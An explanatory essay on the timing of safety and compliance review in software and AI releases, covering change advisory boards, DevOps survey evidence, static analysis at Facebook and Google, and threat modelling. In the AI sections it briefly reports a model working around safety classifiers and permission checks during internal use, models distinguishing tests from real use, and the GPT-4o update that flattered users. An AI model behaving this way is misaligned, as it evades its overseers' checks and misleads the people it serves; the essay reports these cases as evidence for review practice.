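# The timing of safety and compliance review in software and AI releases

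## What a release decision is and where review can enter it

Organisations that build software or AI models usually have someone check the work for safety, security, privacy and legal compliance before it reaches users, and often again afterwards. These checks inform the release decision, which is the choice to deploy, delay, restrict or cancel a software change or AI model. Some checks are gates, which work cannot pass until it meets a stated condition or a named person approves it. Others are advisory reviews, whose findings inform the decision but cannot block the release.

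The timing of a review limits how people can respond to what it finds. A designer can fix a security flaw in a sketch by redrawing it, but if a tester finds the same flaw three days before an announced launch, engineers have to rewrite working code and someone has to decide whether to delay the launch or ship with the flaw. Engineers who only hear from reviewers that late have an obvious reason to treat review as an obstacle.

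### The life of a software change

A software change begins as a design. A developer writes the code, a colleague reads it (code review), and the team tests it, releases it and monitors it for problems. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends a security check at nearly every one of these steps. At the design stage, a qualified person who took no part in the design, an automated process, or both should confirm that the design meets the security requirements. Once the code is written, people or analysis tools should search it for vulnerabilities and record what they find in the developers' issue tracker.

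They recommend a staged rollout, releasing to a small share of users first and widening only if measurements stay acceptable, along with a rollback mechanism that restores the last working configuration if an update fails. A staged rollout turns one release decision into several, and a reviewer's finding can affect the decision each time the release widens. After release, the producer keeps looking for vulnerabilities that were missed before release.

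Booth and colleagues also give the standard argument for starting early: the sooner a team deals with security, the less effort and money it takes to reach the same level of security. Engineers call starting early "shifting left", after a timeline that runs from left to right. The argument is plausible, but the draft states it as a principle and gives no figures.

Teams can hold regular reviews without considering security or privacy in them. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners about code review, and found that most developers did not at first mention security as something they looked for. In interviews for *PrivacyMotiv* (2025), all sixteen participants, who design user interfaces, said they had never conducted a privacy review. Yet design review was routine for nearly all of them, sometimes two or three times a week, from the earliest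 research to just before launch. One had learned of privacy problems from user complaints that reached the marketing team. The sample is small, but these companies had early meetings where someone could have raised privacy.

### The life of an AI model

An AI model starts with a training plan that sets the data, the methods and the amount of computing power. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) places the first stage at data collection and notes that developers make choices there partly by accepting others' earlier choices without discussion. A reviewer who reads the plan can question those choices while they are cheap to change. Changing them later costs more. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

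Training produces checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes checkpoints from various points in training and a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. Its results come from the final checkpoints unless otherwise noted. Tests on an earlier checkpoint give more warning of a problem, but further training may remove that problem or add a new one.

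The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff or systems use the model. Deploying a model internally is already a release decision, and a developer may require a waiting period, which is a fixed minimum time between training and use. Internal use also produces evidence for the decision to release publicly. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

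Before public release, many developers apply a safety framework, a published policy that links test results to required safeguards and release decisions. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their legal duties, spreads review over more stages. Under the part reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, signatories run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points they define in advance, for instance by training compute, stage of development or who has access. They carry out a full risk assessment at least before placing the model on the market, and monitor it afterwards.

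*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues for going further with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AI researchers have tended to write them about deployment alone. In other safety-critical industries, the paper argues, nobody could call a product safe after testing only the finished version and ignoring the decisions that shaped it; engineers do test propellers against bird strikes, but as one step among many. The analogy is limited because a propeller maker can usually trace a failure to a material or a shape, whereas the inner workings of AI models remain poorly understood, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges. AI developers will therefore have to rely more on tests of the finished model, even if they review every earlier step.

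The same report describes an "evaluation gap" in which the results of those pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. It also reports that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use. Some developers also test between the laboratory and full release. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes a sequence from the base model to the particular medical product, and then to silent shadow trials, clinical pilots or staged rollouts before broad deployment. Each step brings the evidence closer to real use but leaves less room to change the model.

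### What each reviewer has to establish

A safety reviewer has to establish whether the product could hurt people through ordinary use, malfunction or misuse. For the most capable models, that includes large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. A security reviewer has to establish whether an attacker could break in, steal data or turn the system against its users. Booth and colleagues count weak configuration settings, wrong assumptions about whom to trust and outdated risk analyses as vulnerabilities, along with coding errors. Safety and security overlap for AI, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) puts both into one category that covers misuse, hostile inputs and attacks.

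Privacy reviewers look at which personal data a product collects, what happens to the data and whether the people it describes could reasonably object. This work often has no fixed place in the schedule. In interviews for *Privacy Engineering in the Wild* (2022), 20 of 30 practitioners named specific events that made them start thinking about privacy, most commonly the start of a new project or the collection of sensitive data. But 29 described a fairly informal process.

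Compliance reviewers check whether a release meets the law, regulations and the organisation's own policies. Much of their evidence is paperwork. DORA, a research programme on how organisations deliver software, notes that compliance typically requires evidence that someone properly authorised every change. Such paperwork can be complete for a dangerous product or incomplete for a harmless one. Anthropic keeps separate documents for catastrophic risks (its Responsible Scaling Policy) and for its duties under Californian and European law (its Frontier Compliance Framework).

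Reviewers need a criterion before they can judge a release. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's false positive rate was higher for Black defendants. The developer, using the same data, replied that the scores met a different standard of fairness, calibration across groups, which roughly means that a given score predicts the same rate of reoffending in each group. A team that has not chosen its criterion before testing starts is likely to be still arguing about it in the last days before launch.

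### Four properties of a review

Reviews differ in when they happen, what evidence the reviewer sees, who decides, and what decisions are available. The UK Department for Education's *Service assessments* describes one such review. A panel of specialists examines a digital service at the end of each of three phases (alpha, private beta and public beta), usually for four hours, against the 14 points of a government standard. A service must be assessed to get spending approval. The panel can grade each point green, amber or red. An amber lets the panel object without refusing outright, and the team usually has up to three months to fix it.

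The evidence available to reviewers depends on their access as well as on timing. Vadlamani and colleagues distinguish internal teams, who can inspect the model and its training pipeline, from outside auditors with partial access and from researchers and users who can only try inputs and look at outputs. Booth and colleagues suggest making a single leader or leadership team accountable for the decision to release software. Regulators often require segregation of duties, meaning that somebody other than the author must approve a change. DORA points out that a teammate can give this approval, so the requirement does not by itself call for a change advisory board, a group outside the development team that approves changes before they go live.

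A release decision can have more outcomes than yes or no. Under the EU Code, in the text that the Future of Life Institute hosts, signatories may have to keep a model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it if its risks are unacceptable. They then add safeguards and assess the risks again before going ahead.

An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o shows that review can come at the right time and still fail if it lacks the other properties. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out the update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the checks before launch. OpenAI ran automated evaluations, had experts try the model by hand and gave it to a small number of users. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by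 malicious users. Tests for hallucination and deception were used more to track progress than to block a launch, and no launch evaluation measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against good evaluation scores and a positive response from trial users, and decided to launch. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and the next day OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

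The testers raised their doubts before the launch, early enough to affect the decision, but their review was advisory and they had no measurement to set against the favourable ones. OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even on qualitative evidence. That seems right, though a feeling that something is off is weak evidence, and OpenAI does not say how many earlier updates drew similar doubts and turned out fine.

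### The time to act

There is a basic condition on any review that comes after the work is finished. A finding can change the release without delaying it only if the days from finished product to planned release are at least the days to test, plus the days to interpret the results, plus the days to fix the problem. With *R* for the days until release and *T*, *I* and *F* for testing, interpreting and fixing:

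*R* ≥ *T* + *I* + *F*

Once the finding is clear, the time left to act is *R* − *T* − *I*, and the fix has to fit within that time.

Suppose a team finishes a file-sharing feature ten days before its planned release. A security tester needs five days, and the team needs two more to work out which results are real and how serious they are. That leaves three days for fixes. If the tester finds that shared links never expire, the team can fix the problem in two days and release on time. If she finds that the feature checks permissions in the user's browser, where an attacker can disable the check, the team needs eight days to move the check to the server. It can then release five days late, hold the feature back, or release it with a known vulnerability. Before the team wrote any code, anyone reviewing the design for security could have asked where permissions would be checked.

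Real schedules are usually tighter than this. Fixes need retesting, so *F* should include a second round of testing. Reviewers also have queues. DfE asks for at least five weeks' notice for an assessment, so a team that booked only on finishing would use up the ten days long before the panel met. Testing an unfinished version moves part of *T* to before the work is finished, but the evidence is then about something that will still change.

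For AI models, *F* varies greatly with the kind of fix. OpenAI reduced the sycophancy within hours by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that deployed models must be corrected sooner than full retraining allows. A developer that tests late would probably favour prompts, filters and access limits over changes to the model itself, regardless of which is the better remedy.

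### How to tell guidance from an obstacle

Vachon, in *Security Mismatch*, describes late review from a developer's point of view. The team is already behind on features for paying customers when new findings appear on the security ticket. The requirements seem to keep changing, and every reviewer seems to bring a new reason to delay. Help Net Security's *Development vs. security* likewise attributes delay, extra work and tension to the habit of treating security as a final checkpoint. Both accounts are plausible, but neither measures how often this happens. An organisation that wants to know whether its own teams leave review until late has to look at what they do.

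| Behaviour | Review as guidance | Review as an obstacle | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | The team consults reviewers while the design is still open | The team submits finished work just before the release date | Dates of first contact and planned release |
| Design | The design changes after comments | The design stays the same whatever reviewers write | Version history |
| Findings | Developers fix them | Findings stay open, or close with no change to the product | Issue tracker |
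| Exemptions | Requests are few and give specific reasons | The team asks for one as a matter of routine | Log of exception requests |
| Coverage | Every release that needs a review has one | Teams relabel or split changes to stay out of scope | List of releases against list of reviews |

None of these signs is reliable on its own. A late submission may result from a long queue. Booth and colleagues treat exceptions as a normal part of the process if someone records the reason and revisits the decision. The fix rate, the share of reported problems that developers resolve, rises when reviewers report only trivial problems. Avoided reviews are the hardest to detect because they leave no record in the reviewers' files.

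DORA suggests measuring how long changes wait for outside approval, and how confident team members are that they know the approval steps and can complete them in time. Waiting time is hard to misread, but confidence is ambiguous, since a team may feel sure of approval because the process is clear or because the reviewers approve everything. Comparing teams is also difficult because those that consult reviewers early may be more careful in general, in which case the timing of review explains less of their better record than it seems to.

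## Approval after the work is finished

A change advisory board reviews a change after developers have written and tested it and want to put it into production, the live system that customers use. Despite the board's name, major changes usually cannot go live without its approval. Because the board first sees the work when the team is ready to release it, the team has very little time to fix any problems the board finds.

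### How a board reaches a decision

*DevOps and CAB* (Stanke and Elemary, 2023) describes the change advisory board at Wendy's, the American restaurant chain, where Elemary was principal architect of the digital ordering platform. The board met on Tuesdays and Thursdays. A team with a finished change had to submit a request through an online tool at least 24 hours before a meeting, or wait for the next one. The team then presented the change, and if the board approved it, the team got a deployment window, a period in which it was safe to release.

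This schedule left little time for fixes. If the board rejected a change on a Tuesday, the team had until Wednesday to fix the problem and resubmit for Thursday. If the fix took three days, the change had to wait until the following Tuesday.

The board mostly sees paperwork. A request typically describes the change, the systems it affects, the tests the team ran and how to reverse the change if it goes wrong. Members rarely read the code. Elemary recalls that members at Wendy's did not necessarily know all the software and hardware involved. DORA warns against relying on a central board to catch errors because people so far from a change may not understand its implications.

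Board members see requests from every team at once, which the developers don't. They can notice that two teams plan to alter the same database on the same night, or that a release falls in the middle of a sales promotion. But they can still miss changes made by outside suppliers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, reported in *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) that most of the firms it reviewed did not track these changes.

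### Why firms adopted boards

Many large organisations took their approval processes from ITIL, a set of practices for running IT services that a British government agency developed in the 1980s. The *2020 State of DevOps Report* from Puppet, a company that sells automation software, cites the owner of ITIL as saying that at least 90% of the Fortune 500 had adopted it. Organisations also used change boards to control what went into a product. Rapid Development's *Chapter 17. Change Board* describes one that included developers, testers, marketers, support staff and managers, and had final authority over proposed changes. It was meant to reduce uncontrolled changes and make the steady growth of features visible.

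Firms say they require approval mainly because changes are risky, and changes do cause many incidents. Financial firms reported nearly 1,000 material incidents to the FCA in 2019 and attributed 17% of them to changes. Among incidents that firms in the FCA's review rated as high severity, the share was 24%.

Firms also need separation of duties. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* cites the payment card industry's security standard and the risk framework for US federal agencies as examples of rules that require it. A board of outsiders meets this requirement in a way that is easy to explain to an auditor.

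The board also produces a dated record of who approved what, which matters to managers personally. In Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*, the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that senior managers at British financial firms may face regulatory action over continuing failures in this area. A firm may therefore want a board even if the board never catches a fault.

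### What waiting does to a release

If a board meets once a week and teams finish changes at a steady rate, each change waits between zero and seven days for a meeting, or 3.5 days on average. At Wendy's, the gaps between meetings were two days and five days. Because more changes finish during the longer gap, the average wait for the next submission deadline would have been about 2.1 days, followed by another day until the meeting and then the wait for a deployment window. This fits Elemary's measurement that changes that took one or two days to build needed at least three more to reach production.

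Changes pile up while they wait, and teams often release them together. Take ten changes, each with an independent 2% chance of being faulty. The chance that the batch contains at least one fault is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18%. Batching does not add any faults, because the same ten changes carry the same risk if a team releases them one by one.

| Ten changes, each with a 2% chance of a fault | Released one at a time | Released together |
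|---|---|---|
| Expected number of faulty changes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of at least one fault among the ten | 18% | 18% |
| Chance that any given release is faulty | 2% | 18% |
| Changes to search when a release fails | 1 | 10 |
| Sound changes withdrawn if the team reverses a release with one fault | 0 | 9 |

Engineers who release one change at a time usually know what broke the system, provided the fault shows up before the next release. If they release ten changes together, they have to search for the cause. When there is only one fault and the tests reproduce it reliably, they can rule out half the remaining changes in each round of testing and find it in at most four rounds. Until then, customers either live with the fault or, if the engineers roll back the release, lose the nine good changes too.

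Waiting might also create a few new faults, because developers forget details and the surrounding code keeps changing while their work is in the queue. The calculation leaves out this effect, and its size is hard to estimate.

Batching also distorts the change failure rate, the share of changes that degrade service and need repair. If a team counts each release as one change, batching ten changes per release is enough to raise its failure rate from 2% to 18%. If a review board caught half of all faulty changes, each approved change would have a 1% chance of a fault, and a batch of ten would have a 9.6% chance. The team's measured failure rate would still be almost five times that of a team with no board and no batching, although its customers would encounter half as many faults.

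### What the surveys found

The best-known evidence against approval boards began with a December 2013 survey of more than 9,200 technical professionals. Puppet Labs published the results in its *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014). DevOps is the practice of making developers and operations staff jointly responsible for running software. The report found that teams that needed outside approval released less often and more slowly. Outside approval had no effect on how quickly they restored service and a negligible effect on failed changes. Teams that relied on peer review of their code performed better.

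Forsgren, Humble and Kim, in *Accelerate*, a 2018 book that draws on the surveys from 2014 to 2017, looked at this more closely. According to *Chapter 7*, a set of study notes on the book, respondents could give one of four answers about how their organisation approved changes:

- An outside manager or board approved every change. These respondents reported worse delivery performance.
- Only high-risk changes needed approval. This made no significant difference.
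- Peers reviewed the changes. Performance was higher.
- There was no approval process. Performance was higher here too.

Outside approval was correlated with longer lead times (the time from committing code to running it in production), less frequent deployment and slower recovery, but not with the change failure rate. Forsgren and colleagues concluded that it was "worse than having no change approval process at all".

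In the 2014 data, the change failure rate did not correlate with any specific practice, including automated testing and version control, which the same analysts recommend. The lack of a correlation with boards is therefore weak evidence that boards don't reduce failures. People's estimates of how often their changes fail may be too rough to show an effect.

For the 2019 report, DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people and built two new measures from their answers. The first was whether they had a formal approval process, in which an outside board or senior manager had to approve significant changes. Respondents with such a process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, a group that typically took one to six months to get committed code into production. The second was whether people clearly understood how to get a change approved. Those who did were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers,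 who got committed code into production in less than a day. DORA again found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures.

These are correlations from a single survey. DORA recruited people through email lists, social media and its own contacts, so the sample probably over-represents organisations that already knew about DevOps. Low performers made up 12% of the sample, or roughly 120 people.

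Boards may not have caused all of the difference. Waiting for a board lengthens lead time almost by definition, and lead time is part of how DORA defines a low performer. But a weekly board adds days, and low performers took months, so organisations with boards must also differ in other ways. For example, old, tangled systems could both slow releases and make managers want a board. DORA checked for the influence of industry, company size and respondents' experience, which rules out some other explanations but not this one.

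Cause and effect may also run the other way. DORA notes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals, which would leave troubled organisations with more boards even where the boards do no harm.

The finding about clarity has a similar problem. DORA's measure of clarity includes confidence in timely approval, and people whose changes go through quickly will have that confidence. Still, explaining an existing process takes little effort, so a firm could reasonably act on the finding without much proof.

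DORA also tested its explanation for why boards might backfire. It proposed that more approvals slow teams down, so they release larger batches less often, and that larger batches fail more. It says the data supported this. If the combined effect were strong, organisations with boards should have higher failure rates, but *Accelerate* found no correlation. The effect may be weak, or boards may catch enough faults to offset it. The surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations.

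The three reports also share authors, so they are not independent replications. Two other groups have studied the question. Puppet, which was running its own survey by 2020, asked more than 2,400 people about committees, several levels of management approval, fixed release windows and rules against developers releasing their own changes. Where these were common, 83% of respondents had a highly inefficient change process, compared with 9% where they were rare. But Puppet's definition of efficiency included needing only one approval and waiting less than two weeks, so firms with many approvals were bound to score badly.

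*The New Change Management*, from the analyst firm Forrester, is more useful because it separates boards from change management in general. Sending every change to a board did not correlate with availability, business results or change failure rate, but effective change management correlated strongly with better availability. Forrester also objects to people citing *Accelerate* as proof against having any process, since the book compared central approval with approval close to the work. This objection is mostly fair, although *Accelerate* did include teams with no approval process, and they did well.

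DORA's recent reports are mainly about AI, and its guidance on change approval still rests on the 2019 survey. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025), in *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, drew on nearly 5,000 responses and concluded that AI amplifies the strengths of good organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the finding on delivery as AI letting teams ship more, often with less stability. *DOP 365* (DevOps Paradox, 2026), a podcast summary of DORA's May 2026 report on the returns from AI, says that organisations without clear workflows and strong reviews "amplify chaos" when they adopt AI.

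AI can increase the number of changes an approval board would have to handle, although none of this evidence retests how well boards work. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify's monthly merged code changes more than doubled with AI, and that the company responded by reviewing its quality and reliability controls. If the weekly batch in the example above doubled to twenty changes, the chance that it contained a fault would rise from 18% to 33%. Peer review may not keep up either, as Harvey's *AI is an Amplifier* (2026) treats code review as a bottleneck.

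### A million changes at financial firms

The FCA's review is a useful check on the surveys because it used firms' own records of changes and incidents. The FCA collected figures from 23 firms, including banks and insurers, covering more than one million changes in 2019, and studied the full change and incident logs of four other firms.

| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that caused an incident |
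|---|---|---|
| All changes | More than 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major changes (high risk or high impact) | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes (rushed, often to fix an incident) | More than 33,000 | 1.5% |

Boards were one of the main controls on major changes. They approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected no changes all year. The FCA said this raises questions about boards as a form of assurance, and suggested that many were acting more as "flight control".

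Major changes got the most scrutiny and still failed more than twice as often as changes in general. This doesn't show that the boards were useless, because firms send changes to a board when they are risky, and nobody knows how often the same changes would have failed without one. People at the FCA's workshops attributed the higher rate to the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of breaking them into smaller pieces.

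A board can also approve most changes and still be useful. Suppose boards had refused one major change in ten, or about 7,500, and a fifth of those would have caused an incident. The boards would have prevented about 1,500 incidents, compared with the 2,600 that major changes did cause. The one-fifth is invented, but the example shows that we learn little from an approval rate unless we know how bad the rejected changes were.

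Boards that rejected nothing may still have been useful. Teams may have prepared more carefully because they had to face the board, or withdrawn weak requests before the meeting. The board may mainly have moved release dates to keep changes from colliding, as the term "flight control" suggests. But the members may also have approved whatever came before them. A firm could find out which happened by counting the requests that teams amended or withdrew and the release dates that the board moved. If all these counts are close to zero, the meeting probably serves little purpose.

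There is some evidence of rubber-stamping elsewhere. Puppet identified a group of firms that combined heavy approvals with a lot of automation. Respondents at these firms said that changes often got approval without proper consideration, and that teams regularly bypassed the process without consequences. Yet they were more confident than any other group that their process worked. Puppet suggests that people who put a lot of effort into a process, and have documents to show for it, tend to believe it has improved things.

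The number of changes makes careful review difficult. Major changes alone average about 57 per firm each week across the 23 firms. A board that met for two hours a week would have about two minutes for each.

Emergency changes go through a faster and lighter process, yet they have a low incident rate. The FCA explains that an incident was often already open for the problem the change was meant to fix, so a failure might not have counted as a new one. It also suggests that staff may take more care with emergency changes. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that firms can skip review safely. Some firms classed almost 20% of their changes as emergencies. The FCA connects heavy use of emergency changes with older systems, but a team facing a slow approval board also has a reason to call its change urgent.

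Some of the review's other findings agree with DORA's. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had fewer incidents per change, and the FCA listed heavy reliance on manual review among the practices that contribute to failure. But firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year also did better, and firms that used DevOps methods more widely had a slightly higher failure rate. The FCA considered the sample too small for a definite conclusion about DevOps. With 23 firms, the same caution should apply to most of its other comparisons.

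### Separation of duties without a board

Separation of duties makes sense whether or not boards catch faults. A developer who can write, approve and release a change alone can hide fraud in it, and an honest developer can miss a mistake that a second person would see. Firms that handle money have good reason to insist on a second person and to keep a record that the developer cannot alter.

When a second person must approve a change, DORA recommends that a teammate do so during code review, with the development platform recording who wrote the change and who approved it. Automated limits can support this, for instance by blocking any change that would raise computing costs above a threshold. Puppet says that a reviewer other than the author, automated deployment, access controls and strong audit logs can often satisfy regulations. However, many auditors believe that the rules forbid anyone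 who writes code from deploying it.

Peer review seems enough to satisfy the basic rule. But a teammate is less independent than a board, because they work to the same deadline and may need a favour in return. They also cannot see what other teams are about to release. Peer reviewers may overlook security too, as Braz and Bacchelli's findings suggest. A firm that drops its board needs some other way to coordinate releases, and probably some outside check on its most dangerous changes.

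When Elemary proposed changing the board at Wendy's, colleagues objected that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on financial reporting by public companies, required the board. Elemary read up on the law and found that it required accurate reporting, fraud prevention, an audit trail and a way to deal with problems in production, but not a board. The obstacle was that the company's auditor had certified the existing process in wording so specific that it named the software tool. The chief technology officer had to reopen the matter with the auditor, which took two and a half months.

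Stanke and Elemary describe how Wendy's then replaced the board in stages. First, a smaller group of engineers who knew the system approved requests in a chat channel, where any two approvals were enough. Next, only changes that significantly affected the architecture had to go through the channel. After that, teams could proceed if nobody objected within 30 minutes to an hour. Finally, teams released first and told the group afterwards. By then, any check before release had to come from code review and automated tests.

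When Elemary's team arrived, Wendy's was deploying about once every six weeks. In September 2023 it deployed more than 30 times. The company had 14 serious incidents in 2021, 13 in 2022, and two in 2023 up to the time of the talk. The drop is encouraging, but the counts may not be comparable, since the earlier figures seem to cover the two most severe classes of incident and the 2023 figure only the most severe. Wendy's had also brought in a new development team, involved testers earlier and reduced handovers between groups. These changes had cut the interval between deployments from six weeks to two while the old board was still in place, and they may also explain some of the drop in incidents.

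## Findings delivered while the work is being done

In code review, a colleague sees a change while its author is still working on it, usually before it has a release date. DORA's surveys linked peer review to better results than outside approval, but they could not isolate the effect of timing. Facebook, now Meta, came closer to isolating it when it delivered findings from the same tool in two ways.

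### Infer at Facebook

Infer is a static analyser, a program that looks for faults in source code without running it. Facebook acquired it in 2013 by buying Monoidics, the startup that built it. One such fault is a null dereference, where a program tries to use an object that doesn't exist, which can crash an app. Facebook can repair its website within hours by changing the code on its own servers, but it can't make people install a new version of a phone app, so it had good reason to catch crashes before release.

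In *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues (2019) describe how they first ran Infer every night on all of Facebook's Android code, read through the list of issues, and assigned 20 to 30 of them to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. They had worked hard on accuracy and believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false positives (reports of faults that could not occur), but developers fixed almost none of the assigned issues.

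The team then set Infer to run whenever a developer submitted a change for code review and to post its findings as comments in the review tool. The fix rate rose to over 70%, even though the analysis and its false-positive rate stayed the same.

Facebook's developers explained that a report about old code forces a developer to put aside the current problem and recall a different one, which takes time and effort. During code review, the author is already thinking about the code. The developers also pointed out that reports from a nightly list often reach the wrong person, because the developer who introduced the fault may have left the company and whoever inherits the report may never have worked on that part of the app. A comment made during code review goes to the person who has just written the change.

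These benefits depend on speed. If Infer took an hour, the developer might have moved on before the comments arrived. The team aimed for an average of 15 to 20 minutes, including the time to fetch and build the code and analyse the versions before and after the change. *Moving Fast with Software Verification*, an earlier account by Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues, gives a target of ten minutes. A full analysis could take more than four hours at that time, so Infer ran one each night and stored the results. When a developer submitted a change, Infer analysed only the altered functions and those that depended on them.

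Infer also normally reports only faults that the change introduces. To tell new faults from old ones, it compares the type of fault and the parts of the error message that don't depend on location. A developer who moves old code to another file therefore isn't shown the faults already in it. The drawback is that developers don't learn about old faults during review. Facebook tracks those by running Infer on the whole codebase, and occasionally holds events where developers fix them.

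### What the comparison can show

Chance cannot explain the difference between the two fix rates. If each of 20 nightly reports had had a 70% chance of a fix, independently of the others, the probability of two or fewer fixes would have been less than one in ten million.

But the switch from a nightly list to code review comments changed more than the timing. The nightly list could include faults that had been in the app for months without causing a noticeable crash, and a developer might reasonably give those a low priority. The review comments covered only new faults. They also went to the developer who wrote the code, rather than to whoever the team guessed was responsible, and colleagues could see them. These differences remain even though the false-positive rates were equal, because a correct report can still be unimportant.

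The comparison by Distefano and colleagues is strong evidence that the new arrangement as a whole worked much better. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from timing, though a company deciding where to show its findings may not need to know that. Facebook could have isolated the effect of timing by holding back a random half of the new findings until the next morning, then sending them to the same authors, but Distefano and colleagues do not describe such a test.

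The fix rate is also an imperfect measure. The team counts a report as acted on if the developer revises the code change so that the report no longer appears, which would include rewriting a harmless line to silence a false alarm. A lower fix rate can also accompany more valuable findings. When Facebook added an analysis for data races, where two parts of a program access the same data at once and at least one alters it, developers acted on only about half of the reports. They said they appreciated the reports anyway, because these faults are hard to track down by other means.

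### A separate route for security engineers

Facebook built another analyser, Zoncolan, for the more than 100 million lines of code behind its website and internal tools. It tracks data an attacker could control, such as text typed into a form, and reports when that data can reach a sensitive operation. In one example from Distefano and colleagues, an attacker could alter a form for adding someone to a group so that submitting it deleted the user's account.

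Most developers are not security experts, so Zoncolan's findings go to different people depending on how reliable they are:

- For the most reliable categories, Zoncolan comments directly on the change under review, explains how an attacker could exploit the flaw and refers to past incidents.
- Less certain findings on new changes go to the security engineer on call, who can check the report, block the change and help the author rewrite it.
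- Everything else goes onto a list covering the whole codebase. Security engineers search and sort the list, and give product teams a task and some guidance when they find a real problem.

About a third of Zoncolan's categories were in use at code review when the article came out. Over six months, code review accounted for 211 severe issues and the list for 122, more than a third of the total, even though a similar list had failed completely with Infer. The obvious difference is that security engineers are paid to look for vulnerabilities anywhere in the code, so a report about old code doesn't interrupt their work. Late findings can evidently be useful if it is someone's job to deal with them.

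The team reports that people acted on about 80% of Zoncolan's findings. This is not directly comparable with Infer's 70%, because for findings on the list, an action could mean that a security engineer created a task for a product team, even if no one fixed the problem.

### Google's experience with Tricorder

Google had a failure similar to Facebook's. It ran FindBugs, a Java analyser, every night and put the results on a dashboard that engineers seldom used. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) lists reasons why developers ignore such tools. The tool may sit outside their normal work or take too long to run. Its warnings may be impossible to act on, or wrong often enough that developers stop trusting them. The faults it reports may also be possible in theory but never occur in practice.

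*Tricorder*, by Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, describes a later Google platform that shows findings from many analysers as comments during code review. Each comment has a "not useful" button, and Google tunes the system to keep the rate of such responses below 10%. By 2018 most Google engineers used the company's analysis tools daily. Sadowski and colleagues report that engineers chose to fix thousands of issues a day before the code entered the shared codebase. They give no comparison group, so this doesn't show how many of the issues engineers would have fixed anyway.

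Google counts a report as an "effective false positive" if developers take no positive action after seeing it, even if the report is technically correct. By that definition, almost all of Infer's nightly reports were false positives, although Facebook's team thought at least 80% of them were right. This seems a better measure for anyone running a review, since a correct finding that everybody ignores doesn't improve the product. But it could lead a company to drop warnings that developers are wrong to ignore.

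Google deploys only analysis tools with low false-positive rates, and the tools it had deployed widely by 2018 were relatively simple. Facebook chose more complex analyses because it worried more about missed faults. When its team looked at fixes for null dereferences, data races and security issues in 2017, more than half involved reasoning across several procedures. A tool that checks one procedure at a time would have missed those faults. Neither company has published a trial of the other's approach on its own code, so it is hard to say which better balances false positives against missed faults.

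### Reviewing the design

Even code review comes too late for some problems, because by then the developer has already built on a flawed design. In threat modelling, a team reviews a system's security before anyone writes the code. The team draws a diagram of how data will move through the system and marks the trust boundaries, where data passes from something an attacker might control to something the system relies on. Then it works out what an attacker could do at each boundary.

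Microsoft's engineers developed a checklist for this called STRIDE, which stands for six kinds of threat:

- spoofing (pretending to be someone else)
- tampering with data
- repudiation (being able to deny an action afterwards)
- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege (gaining powers that a user should not have)

For each plausible threat, the team changes the design, adds a safeguard, or accepts the risk and records why.

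The file-sharing feature described earlier checked permissions in the user's browser. On a diagram, the request to open a file crosses a boundary between the browser and the server. Under "tampering", someone would ask what happens if the user alters the request, and the team would see that the server has to check permissions itself. At this stage the team only has to change the diagram. A static analyser might never find the problem, because the code does what its author intended.

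Microsoft made threat modelling part of its Security Development Lifecycle, which became mandatory for most of its products in 2004. Teams receive security training and set security requirements at the start. They model threats during design, run static analysers while coding, and attack the product during testing. Before release, a final security review checks that the team has done all this and dealt with the findings. This review can still block the release, but it should produce fewer surprises than a review by people seeing the work for the first time.

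Microsoft reported fewer vulnerabilities in the first year of Windows Vista, which it built under the lifecycle, than in the first year of Windows XP. But Microsoft had changed its training, tools, design and testing together, so the comparison is weak evidence about threat modelling in particular. Threat modelling also depends heavily on who takes part, and a STRIDE checklist can only partly make up for a lack of security expertise.

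### Do late fixes cost many times more?

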